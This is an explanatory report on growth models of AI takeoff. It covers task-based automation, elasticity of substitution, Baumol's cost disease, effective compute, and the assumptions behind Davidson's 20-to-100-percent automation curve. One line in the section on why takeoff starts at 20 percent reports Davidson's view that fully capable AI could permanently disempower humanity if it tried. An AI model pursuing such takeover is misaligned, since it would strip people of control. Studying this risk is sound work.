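# Partial and Full Automation Thresholds in Models of AI Takeoff and Economic Growth

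## Background: how economists model a share of tasks done by machines

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks, such as ploughing a field, welding a car door or checking an invoice. At any given time, machines do a fraction β of these tasks, called the automated share, and people do the rest. Several models of AI progress use β as their main measure. The models are used to estimate how long β will take to rise, for example from 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work to all of it, and how fast the economy will grow in the meantime. Growth here means the yearly rise in output, the total value of the goods and services the economy produces.

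Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of an automation process that goes back more than 200 years and includes electricity, combustion engines and semiconductors. This lets them check a model against the historical record, but a model fitted to earlier automation could miss whatever is different about AI.

### Zeira's model

The economist Joseph Zeira published an especially simple version in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues restate it. Output depends on n tasks, multiplied together:

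Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Y is output, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents show how much each task matters, and they add up to one. If a task has an exponent of 0.1, doing 1 percent more of it raises output by about 0.1 percent. A task that no machine can do needs one unit of labour for each unit of the task. After automation, one unit of capital does the same job. (Capital means machines, buildings, software and anything else that people make in order to produce other things.)

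Now suppose firms divide their capital and labour among the tasks so as to get the most output. Each automated task gets capital in proportion to its exponent, and each remaining task gets labour by the same rule. The capital terms then gather into one and the labour terms into another. Apart from a constant, the result is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is all the capital, L is all the labour and α is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. If every task matters equally, α is simply β: with three tasks out of ten automated, both equal 0.3.

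The same α also determines how income is divided between capital and labour. In a competitive economy, a unit of capital earns what it adds to output. One percent more capital adds α percent to output, so the owners of capital receive a fraction α of all income (the capital share) and workers receive the other 1 − α (the labour share). If Zeira's model were right, the capital share in the national accounts would equal the share of tasks done by machines.

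The growth rate takes one more step. Let technology A grow at a rate g, and let people invest a constant fraction of output. In the long run capital then grows as fast as output. Growth in output per worker, g_y, is therefore the growth of technology plus α times the growth of capital per worker, which is itself g_y:

g_y = g + α × g_y, so g_y = g / (1 − α)

With g at 1 percent and α at one third, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year. Raising α to one half increases growth to 2 percent. Growth exceeds g because some of the added output is reinvested in machines. When α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which allows 1 percent more machines. Those machines add a third of a percent to output, which allows more machines that add a ninth, and the series 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … sums to 1.5. With more automation, each round of reinvestment adds a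 larger fraction of what the previous round added. At α = 0.9 growth would be 10 percent a year, and at α = 1 the formula no longer gives a finite growth rate.

The multiplier in Zeira's model also appears wherever production combines an input that investment can accumulate with one that it cannot. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive the same expression for an economy in which machines can replace all the workers and land is the scarce input.

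### The problem of stable shares

Zeira's model implies that the capital share and the growth rate should both rise as automation spreads, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. Trammell and Korinek describe two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share. Both held across industrial countries for decades afterwards. In the United States, the capital share of private business averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Yet automation continued throughout this period, and in Zeira's model each newly automated task raises α. One combine harvester came to replace dozens of farm workers, robots took over spot-welding in car plants, and typists and elevator operators largely disappeared.

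The labour share has become much less stable since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to bureau data cited in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as the bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The labour share index on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED page *Nonfarm Business Sector* fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter.

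Under Zeira's formula, the fall in labor's share from 63.9 to 52.8 percent would imply growth about a fifth faster for the same g. But applying the formula this way would be rash, because the fall may have causes other than automation. Capital's share here is everything workers do not receive, including profits that firms make because they face little competition. The fall also does not resolve the earlier puzzle of why the shares moved little over many decades of automation.

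One solution, which Aghion and colleagues credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people may invent new tasks about as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the fraction α stays constant. Aghion and colleagues instead change how the tasks combine.

### Elasticity of substitution and weak links

Multiplying the tasks together relies on an assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift their use from one task towards another when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. In Zeira's model σ is exactly 1, so if a task gets 10 percent cheaper, firms use about 10 percent more of it relative to the others, and its share of total spending does not change.

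A more general form leaves σ open. It goes by the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the model reduces to Zeira's case. When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the tasks are substitutes, so plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the tasks are complements. For example, a ρ of −0.5 gives a σ of two thirds.

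The value of σ makes a large difference. If an economy starts with one unit of every task and half the tasks then increase tenfold, output rises to about 3.2 times its original level when σ = 1, 2.3 times when σ is two thirds, and only 1.3 times when σ is 0.3. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of half the tasks.

This is why economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The idea is also called "O-ring theory", after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who work at these desks are not 100 million times more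 productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

The parameter σ describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Within a single task, these models assume that a machine able to do the task replaces workers completely, unit for unit. For example, a perfect automatic translator replaces translators, but its output does not replace a plumber's.

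### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol showed in 1967 that when tasks are complements, faster production in one task shifts workers into the others, so further improvements in that task add less and less to output. For example, a town might have 20 workers and want exactly one shirt for every haircut. If a worker can sew one shirt or give one haircut a day, ten people sew, ten cut hair, and the town gets ten of each. Then a new machine lets a worker make ten shirts a day. Because people still want only one shirt per haircut, most of the sewers become barbers. The town now has about 18 barbers and two shirt makers, who produce about 18 haircuts and 18 shirts a day. A second tenfold improvement in shirt making raises output to just under 20 of each, a gain of only 9 percent.

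Barbers have not got any worse at their work, yet a haircut that used to cost one shirt now costs a hundred. Shirts have shrunk from half of all spending to about 1 percent. This is Baumol's cost disease: the activities that improve fastest take up less and less of the economy, and the ones that barely improve come to dominate it and set its pace. (The town is an extreme case, with σ at zero. Any σ below 1 produces a milder version.)

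The history of computers seems consistent with σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has increased by a factor of 50 million. Businesses bought vastly more computing but ended up spending a smaller share of their income on it.

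Baumol's effect also explains how automation can spread without pushing up the capital share. Aghion and colleagues divide capital evenly among the automated tasks and labour evenly among the rest, which gives

capital share ÷ labour share = (β / (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

More automation raises β and with it the capital share. But investment keeps raising K relative to L, which lowers the capital share because ρ is negative and what machines make becomes cheap. With ρ = −0.5, half the tasks automated and four units of capital for each unit of labour, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, so a third of income goes to capital. If capital then quadruples with no new automation, its share falls to a fifth. To bring it back to a third, the automated share of tasks has to rise from 50 to about 61 percent.

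The capital share can therefore be one third at both β = 0.5 and β = 0.61, so it no longer measures automation, and estimating β requires other evidence. The two forces also may not cancel out. Aghion and colleagues find that the outcome depends on detailed assumptions about how automation happens, and say that economists do not yet know enough to choose those assumptions.

In the same set-up, automation makes labour more productive and capital less productive, a result that Aghion and colleagues call surprising. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, while the existing machines are spread over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in data for US private business between 1950 and 2023, when the productivity term attached to labour grew by 2.3 percent a year and the one attached to capital fell by 1.0 percent a year. Automation is one explanation of the fall.

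Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in general. A survey by Gechert and colleagues finds a mean of 0.3, and newer studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures already include firms handing tasks over to machines, which makes replacement look easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses ρ = −0.5, which is equivalent to a σ of two thirds. Davidson calls the evidence for this value only weakly relevant. It is near the top of the range and makes bottlenecks much less severe than a σ of 0.3 does. All of this evidence comes from past technology.

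### Semi-endogenous growth

So far technology has simply improved at a given rate g. For AI that will not do, because AI may speed up the research that improves technology. The models therefore need an equation that links research to progress, and most of them take it from work that Charles Jones published in 1995. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, has it in this form, once for hardware and once for software:

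growth rate of T = θ × R^λ × T^(−φ)

T is the level of the technology and R is spending on research. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall, and λ measures how much progress increases when more is spent at one time. If φ, the key term, is positive, each further improvement is harder to find because researchers have already picked the easy ideas. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

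If λ = 1 and φ = 2, research spending has to quadruple each time the technology doubles to keep progress at the same percentage rate. Research that grows by 4 percent a year then supports technology growth of 2 percent a year. If research spending stays flat, progress continues but keeps slowing. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It is "endogenous" because progress comes from research inside the model, and "semi" because a fixed amount of research cannot sustain a steady growth rate, as it could if φ were 0.

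In Jones's original model, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population in the long run. But if machines take over research tasks one after another, the same number of people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so effective research effort grows even when the population does not.

### Effective compute

Growth theorists often let β rise by assumption. In models built around AI, β is driven by effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent on training an AI with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer with 2025 software and a hundred times as many FLOP would then have a thousand times the effective compute.

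For the largest training run (the computation that produces a trained AI system), Davidson splits the quantity into software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. The quantity is the product of these factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. *GATE* includes the fact that a more efficient algorithm improves every chip already in use, while a better chip helps only whoever buys it.

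The software factor is hard to estimate. *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, which multiplies efficiency by between 13 and 100 over five years. Davidson assumes a doubling only every two and a half years, or a factor of four over the same period, on the cautious view that algorithms for training very general AI improve more slowly than algorithms for a particular benchmark. A single number may also be inadequate, since Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute leaves out the amount and quality of data, and that a new algorithm may help more at some scales of computation than at others.

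### Three families of model

Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model starts with an engineering estimate of how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do a given share of cognitive tasks. It then simulates how quickly research and spending would supply that compute, with AI speeding up the research as it takes over more of the work. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI describes coding and running this simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, for Davidson's report.

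*GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) also links effective compute to automated tasks, and automated tasks to output. It differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment is decided. Davidson sets the growth of human investment by judgement, whereas in *GATE* a hypothetical planner divides output between consumption, computing, research and ordinary capital to maximise the total value of present and future consumption.

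The task-based growth models build directly on Zeira's and include little or no engineering detail. Aghion and colleagues choose a path for β, the share of tasks done by machines, and work out the resulting growth and income shares. Jones and Tonetti measure automation in US data and then model β as a result of research, with each task passing from people to machines when a machine can do it more cheaply.

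## What "20 percent" and "100 percent" automated mean

Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 percent. Almost every word in these milestones has a special meaning. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines the terms briefly, and the full *Takeoff speeds report* explains them at length.

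### Which tasks count, and for how much

A cognitive task is any part of someone's work that the brain does, or that a person could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of the work people do on site. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not turning the wrench. An AI that could do every cognitive task would not replace the plumber, because somebody would still have to turn the wrench, perhaps while the AI gave instructions over a headset.

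Tasks are also much smaller than jobs. Davidson uses "task" to mean the smallest pieces of work, so an AI can either do a task or not. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a popular summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, refers instead to AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, which could be very different. If AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every job, it could do 20 percent of tasks but no entire job. Davidson cites research by Brynjolfsson that found roughly this pattern: most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could do, but few consist entirely of such tasks.

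Davidson weights each task by the total pay people earned while doing it in 2020. Suppose 100,000 clerks on $40,000 a year spend half their time checking invoices, and 10,000 lawyers on $200,000 a year spend half their time drafting contracts. The clerks earn $2 billion for checking and the lawyers earn $1 billion for drafting, so checking invoices has twice the weight. More precisely, a task's weight is the percentage by which output would rise if the economy did 1 percent more of it, like the exponents in Zeira's model. Pay gives the same answer if the economy uses its workers and machines efficiently. A plumber thinks and works with their hands at the same time, so somebody has to judge how much of the pay is for thinking.

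The weights stay at their 2020 values because automation changes how much tasks are worth. In the town of barbers and shirt makers, mechanising sewing counts as automating half of the economy under the original weights, but would count as only 1 percent under the final ones.

### What "readily" rules out

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their software and working practices to use AI for it, and could finish adapting them within a year if they made it a priority. The task counts even if they never make the change. For example, if a hospital could profitably hand its appointment scheduling to an AI after six months of work but never does, the AI can still readily do the scheduling.

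If an insurer would have to spend five years reorganising its records before an AI could assess claims, that AI cannot readily assess claims, however well it would do so afterwards. The task would count once a better AI could work with the existing records, or once less than a year of reorganising remained.

In Davidson's simulation, the tasks that AI can perform depend only on the effective compute in the largest training run so far. The simulation omits the fact that automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Davidson agrees that this is a flaw, and thinks that fixing it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs somewhat less likely. He considers the error small compared with the uncertainty about how much training AI needs.

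### Performing a task and automating it

AI can perform a task if a single copy of an AI can do it. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it now.

Suppose an AI can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, but the world has only enough chips to replace half the people who do them. Then AI has not reached the 20 percent automation milestone. If all the chips were used for some of these tasks and people kept doing the others, AI could automate about 10 percent of cognitive tasks, assuming each dollar of wages takes the same amount of computing to replace.

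The number of AI copies needed to replace people can also rise as AI automates more tasks. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion emails of similar quality before it can replace them all. The people who used to write emails may then spend more time programming, so it takes more copies of the AI to replace all the programmers.

The choice of measure usually changes Davidson's results by less than a year, because chips are rarely scarce in his simulations. An AI that takes a huge amount of computing to train can only arrive once the world has that much computing. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Together with his other assumptions, this implies that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time it trained the first one. If AGI took much less computing to train, it would arrive when the world had fewer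 chips, and the choice of measure would matter more.

The cost of running the AI gets less attention. At the prices in the full report, ten Nvidia A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together matched a standard estimate of the brain's computing speed. Davidson therefore expects AI to be cheaper than people at almost any task it can do. He acknowledges that the first AI able to do a task might be very expensive to run, in which case the date when automating the task becomes profitable would be more informative than the date when AI can first do it.

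Both milestones describe what AI could do. Actual use may come years later, for example because of regulation or caution.

### Why takeoff starts at 20 percent

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5 percent would be too low, because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles. By 50 percent, AI might already have transformed the economy, so a measure that started there would miss much of the change. At 100 percent, AI could replace all human cognitive work. Davidson thinks it very likely that such AI could permanently disempower humanity if it tried.

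To give a sense of scale, Davidson converts 20 percent into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers:

20% × 50% × $100 trillion = $10 trillion a year

This may be too high, because much paid work is partly physical, or too low, because cheap AI would probably do more of each task than people did.

Elsewhere in the full report, Davidson gets about $20 trillion for the same 20 percent. If AI took over a fifth of the tasks, workers would move to the remaining tasks, each of which would then have 25 percent more workers. If investment also raised capital by 25 percent, output would rise by 25 percent. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from this extra capital. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where workers receive half of all income, 25 percent more labour with no new capital raises output by only about 12 percent, or $12 trillion. The $10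 trillion estimate is therefore closer to the immediate effect, and the $20 trillion estimate is closer to the effect after capital has grown too.

Another threshold comes at 6 percent, before takeoff begins at 20 percent. Davidson assumes that at 6 percent, governments, militaries and large technology companies "wake up" to what AI is worth and invest much faster. In the simulation, annual growth in the labour and equipment used for hardware research jumps from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. The fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run starts to roughly triple each year until it reaches a cap.

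In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that automating 6 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Investors would plausibly notice AI with that much potential, but they might notice much sooner, for example after an impressive demonstration. The 6 percent figure is a guess. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary has 3 percent instead, and Davidson calls his assumptions about investment before and after investors notice "hacky". Real investors would also change their minds at different times.

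### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

Davidson also considered defining takeoff as the time economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent a year (the full report uses 5 to 20 percent). Governments already measure growth, and 5 percent would be unusual for the world economy, which has recently grown about 3 percent a year. Its five-year average growth last exceeded 5 percent in 1974.

The drawback is that AI could improve enormously without much effect on growth. Building a house takes materials and equipment, however much thinking goes into it. Davidson guesses that if AI automated all cognitive tasks and the world could run unlimited copies of it, but had no additional physical capital, output would rise about sixfold and then stop. The full report puts this limit at about fourfold. A tenfold increase in AGIs, from 100 billion to a trillion, might therefore raise output by much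 less than a factor of two. Growth could also come only after AI had become dangerous.

The share of tasks follows AI's abilities more closely, but nobody can measure it well. In principle, researchers could list what every worker does and ask whether AI could do it after limited reorganisation, but they would have to make many arbitrary judgements. Davidson admits that measures like this risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". He suggests that a sceptic could treat the percentage simply as a scale from today's AI to AGI. That would be enough to run the simulation, but the results would be hard to check against events.

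### New tasks and a fixed list

The list of tasks is fixed as of 2020, but people keep taking up new ones. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and Davidson suggests that more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did then may have since been automated. People still have plenty of work, much of it in occupations that did not exist in 1700. Similarly, an AI that could do every cognitive task from 2020 might not be able to do some of the tasks people take up later.

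Davidson says the automation in this example did not cause explosive growth because it happened slowly. In the models he uses, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold if people invest enough in machines. A tenfold rise over 300 years is growth of about 0.8 percent a year, while the same rise over ten years is about 26 percent a year. He also expects AI to go on to automate everything, which past technology did not do.

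Davidson accepts that new tasks are a problem and proposes treating each one as a new use for an old task that AI still cannot do. For example, if many people began to settle disputes between AI systems, the model could represent this as more demand for the kind of judgement that mediators already used in 2020. Baumol's effect already raises the value of the tasks that people still do as automation spreads, and anyone who expects many new tasks can strengthen this effect by lowering ρ. They should also set the training requirement for AGI high enough to cover the new tasks.

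But these changes alter what the parameters mean. The parameter ρ would have to reflect both substitution and how quickly people invent tasks that AI cannot do, and the second needs different evidence. Davidson also suggests raising ρ if AI makes entirely new ways of working possible, so a single number would have to capture two effects that push it in opposite directions.

The training requirement has a more serious problem, because it would have to cover whatever tasks exist when AGI arrives. To set it, a user would need to know roughly when AGI will arrive and how the economy will have changed by then, which the simulation is meant to predict. The effective FLOP gap, the difference in training requirements between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do 100 percent, has the same problem.

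How much this matters depends on how long automation takes. If AI gets from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, as in Davidson's median forecast, and starts soon, the economy's tasks will probably still look much like those of 2020. If that takes several decades, the 2020 list could become a poor guide to what is left for people to do, and adjusting ρ would not fix that. Davidson says he finds the percentage of cognitive tasks less useful and meaningful because of this objection.

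### All cognitive tasks and all tasks

In the growth models of Aghion and colleagues, β is the automated share of all tasks in the economy, including physical ones such as ploughing and welding. When β reaches 100 percent, production no longer needs people. Davidson's 100 percent covers only cognitive tasks, so people could still have physical work to do.

Leaving even a small share of tasks to people can greatly reduce growth. Suppose physical work that only people can do makes up 20 percent of all tasks and machines do everything else. In Zeira's model, with technology improving by 1 percent a year, output per worker would grow by 5 percent a year. If machines did the physical work too, the growth rate would not be finite. If tasks are complements, the physical work also limits how much the automated tasks can add to output.

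Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses an even narrower category than Davidson's. It looks at tasks that people could do remotely, to predict what computer-using AI agents might soon automate. A plumber's decisions while repairing a pipe would probably not count as remote work, though Davidson counts them as cognitive.

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, is simpler than his definition because it leaves out physical labour. All human work in the model is cognitive, so AI that automates 100 percent of cognitive tasks leaves nothing for people to do. The only other tasks are a fixed set that machines and equipment perform and that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson says a better model would include physical labour and a separate process in which robots gradually take it over.

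## How training compute is turned into a share of tasks

In the Full Takeoff Model, every cognitive task has a training requirement, which is the effective compute it would take to train an AI that can readily perform the task. Once the largest training run exceeds that requirement, AI can do the task. Plotting the share of tasks within reach against effective compute gives a curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. (Tasks in hardware and software research have their own curve, with slightly lower requirements, and *GATE* has a different curve again.)

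Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, and he estimated that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with the same algorithms. The ratio between the two, four orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap. He considered anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Better algorithms count as more effective compute, so they do not change how much effective compute a given share of tasks requires.

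The 10^36 figure is based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates training requirements partly by comparing AI with the brain. Its median for AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster is 10^35 FLOP, and Davidson adds a factor of ten because he thinks AGI is harder. *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a much lower estimate for transformative AI, centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The standard deviation is about three orders of magnitude, so roughly a third of the probability lies outside the range from 10^29 to 10^35.

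### Evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

Davidson thought no AI was close to doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks when he wrote, so he had to estimate the gap indirectly. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each of several kinds of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

The AI that already exists limits how large the gap can be. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below 10^36. Davidson guessed that a run 300 times larger would still fall short of 20 percent, which lowers the limit to about nine orders of magnitude. He derived a tighter limit from estimates of AI's market value, which had doubled about every two years while the largest runs grew tenfold over the same interval. If AI could do 1 percent of tasks in 2022, it would need more than four further doublings to reach 20 percent, and so more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The gap would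 then be at most 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson did not know how reliable the market estimates were, and all these limits depend on the guess that AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. If AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP, he would expect a gap of two or three orders of magnitude, and if it needed 10^38 or more, he would expect five or six.

Another approach is to ask how much AI improves as compute increases. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that two more improvements of this size would take AI from performing 20 percent of language tasks to performing all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude in effective compute. He lowered this to four because researchers had since found a more efficient balance between model size and the amount of data. This estimate rests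 on one person's impression of two language models. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which it puts two orders of magnitude higher. The improvement looked smaller than the step from 20 to 100 percent of jobs would be, which suggests a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.

The board game Go gives a firmer estimate for a much narrower ability. An intermediate amateur and the world's best player are about 2,800 points apart in Elo, a rating based on players' results against each other. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points. Crossing that range therefore took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute.

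A single game can't show how much harder some kinds of work are than others, so Davidson uses Lukas Finnveden's projections of how language models would improve on a set of standard tests. In these projections, reaching 90 percent on the hardest test takes four or five orders of magnitude more compute than reaching it on the easiest. Davidson subtracts up to two orders of magnitude to account for more efficient training and for a test that closely resembles the models' training data. He then adds two because paid work varies more than the tests do, and arrives at about five. He also notes that AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft partly by trial and error, took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size. If some jobs need that kind of learning and others do not, the gap could be as large as eight orders of magnitude.

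Comparisons of brain size suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain that is 10 percent larger goes with an IQ about 4.5 points higher. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, which Davidson treats as enough to go from below 20 percent of tasks to nearly all of them. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a tenfold larger model needs 100 times the compute, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. If a larger brain learns from the same experience as a smaller one, the gap is only one. Comparing chimpanzee and human brains also gives one or two orders of magnitude, while comparing rat and human brains gives four to six. The IQ estimate extrapolates a modest correlation far beyond the range of people it came from. All of these estimates also assume that the same tasks are hard for AI and for people, but some tasks that are hard for people,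 such as multiplying seven-digit numbers, are easy for a calculator.

The difficulty of automating only part of a job also suggests a smaller gap. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks and jobs that each require 90 of them. If it is impractical to bring AI into a job until it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks, AI will be of little use in any job until it is close to being able to do all the tasks. Because "readily" allows only a year for reorganising work, AI might then reach 20 percent shortly before it reaches 100 percent. Davidson gives this argument a weight of 4, but it provides no estimate of how much smaller the gap would be.

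Cotra's concept of horizon length, by contrast, suggests a larger gap in training compute between the easiest and hardest tasks. Horizon length is how long an AI has to work before its developers can tell whether a change to the AI helped. An AI that drafts sentences gets feedback within seconds, while one that manages a project might need months. If the first 20 percent of tasks needed a horizon of ten seconds and the hardest needed a month, training for the hardest would take over five orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson gives this consideration a weight of only 2. He doubts that the concept is useful and does not know whether AI that can do 20 percent of tasks would have a much shorter horizon than AGI.

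Davidson's figure of four is a compromise between all these estimates. An external reviewer argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that much of the evidence does not measure the gap, which is the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for AI. Progress within Go is therefore weak evidence about its size. AI had already passed the best people in some fields without approaching beginners in others. The reviewer also objects to averaging the estimates. The brain comparisons leave out differences between tasks, so they show only that the gap is at least one or two, and when several estimates are minimums, the largest should count for most. On this view four is probably too low, and the spread among language tests might have to be added to the extra compute needed for learning by trial and error, giving more than eight.

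This criticism seems right about the brain and Go estimates, but it does not apply to the argument about partial automation, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap. The reviewer also thought a new technique might bring AGI within a few years, even if the estimated gap was large.

### From two estimates to a whole curve

The simulation needs a training compute requirement for every share of tasks, but Davidson supplies only the top of the curve and the gap. The code fills in the rest with a fixed formula. Let u be the seventh root of the gap. The table shows the formula with Davidson's best guesses and with a second set of values in which AGI requires 1,000 times as much training compute but the requirement for 20 percent of tasks is the same.

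| Share of cognitive tasks | Formula | Top 10^36, gap 10^4 (u = 3.7) | Top 10^39, gap 10^7 (u = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | top / u^4 | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | top / u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top / u^8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | top / u^9.5 | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |
| 0% | top / u^10.5 | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^28 |

The code connects these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. With the best-guess values, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 percentage points to the share of tasks near the bottom of the curve and about 22 near the top. Davidson chose this shape because each tenfold increase up to 2022 seemed to have made very few tasks possible, so later increases would have to add more.

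The distance from the bottom of the curve to 20 percent is always half the gap. Davidson says in his full report that he thinks the distance from about 1 percent to 20 percent is at least as large as the gap itself, but that using this figure would have ruled out some combinations he wanted users to be able to try. For example, if AGI needed 10^30 FLOP and the gap were four orders of magnitude, AI would have reached 1 percent at about 10^22 FLOP. Training runs 300 times that size had already taken place, and AI's revenues were far too small for it to be doing so much. Halving the distance reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because the curve in this example still starts at 10^24 FLOP, below the largest run of 2022.

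Later AI systems have also tested the bottom of the curve. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The update also estimates that existing AI could automate roughly 1 to 10 percent of the tasks in AI research. Growing twelvefold a year from mid-2022, the largest training run would reach about 6 × 10^28 effective FLOP in mid-2026. At that level, the 2023 curve for the general economy would still show no automation, and the curve for AI research requires only slightly less compute. The update therefore cuts the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP.

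This inference goes from the easiest tasks to the hardest, so it depends on the shape of the curve. If AI does a few percent of research tasks earlier than expected, that is direct evidence about the compute needed for the easiest tasks, but it is evidence about the hardest tasks only if the gap between the two requirements is roughly known. Someone who accepted Davidson's stated view of the lower part of the curve would put the requirement for 1 percent of tasks at about 10^28 FLOP, and could explain the early automation while leaving the requirement for AGI at 10^36 FLOP.

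The horizontal axis may be unreliable too. The reviewer compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with older LSTM networks and found that the advantage of transformers grew with compute. If that trend continued, their advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24. In that case, no single factor would convert today's FLOP into 2020 FLOP, and each task's position on the curve would depend on which algorithms developers used to automate it.

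### When harder tasks make easy ones easier

In the second set of values in the table, AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than in the first and the 20 percent point is the same, but the 5 percent point is about a twelfth of what it was. The drop comes from the formula, which stretches the lower part of the curve whenever the gap widens, and not from any change in the easy tasks. Because the 20 percent point is fixed, the lower part can only stretch downwards.

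The training compute required to automate 6 percent of tasks, Davidson's wake-up point, falls about tenfold, so investment accelerates about two and a half years sooner. Assuming that AGI is harder to build therefore makes the early milestones arrive earlier in the model.

The effect can appear even if both points become harder to reach. Suppose AGI needs 3 × 10^29 FLOP with a gap of 100, and a user raises these to 10^33 FLOP and 10^5, respectively. The compute required for 20 percent of tasks more than triples, but the compute required for 5 percent falls by a factor of about 3.5.

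A critic of the model has proposed an alternative curve without this link. It sets the lower points as fixed fractions of the training compute required for 20 percent of tasks. Automating 10 percent of tasks takes 0.139 of that amount, 5 percent takes 0.037, and the curve starts at 0.01. The 50 percent point is a weighted average of the requirements for 20 and 100 percent, with a weight of about 0.005 on the 100 percent requirement. The fractions reproduce Davidson's curve at his best guesses, so the two curves differ only when a user changes the inputs.

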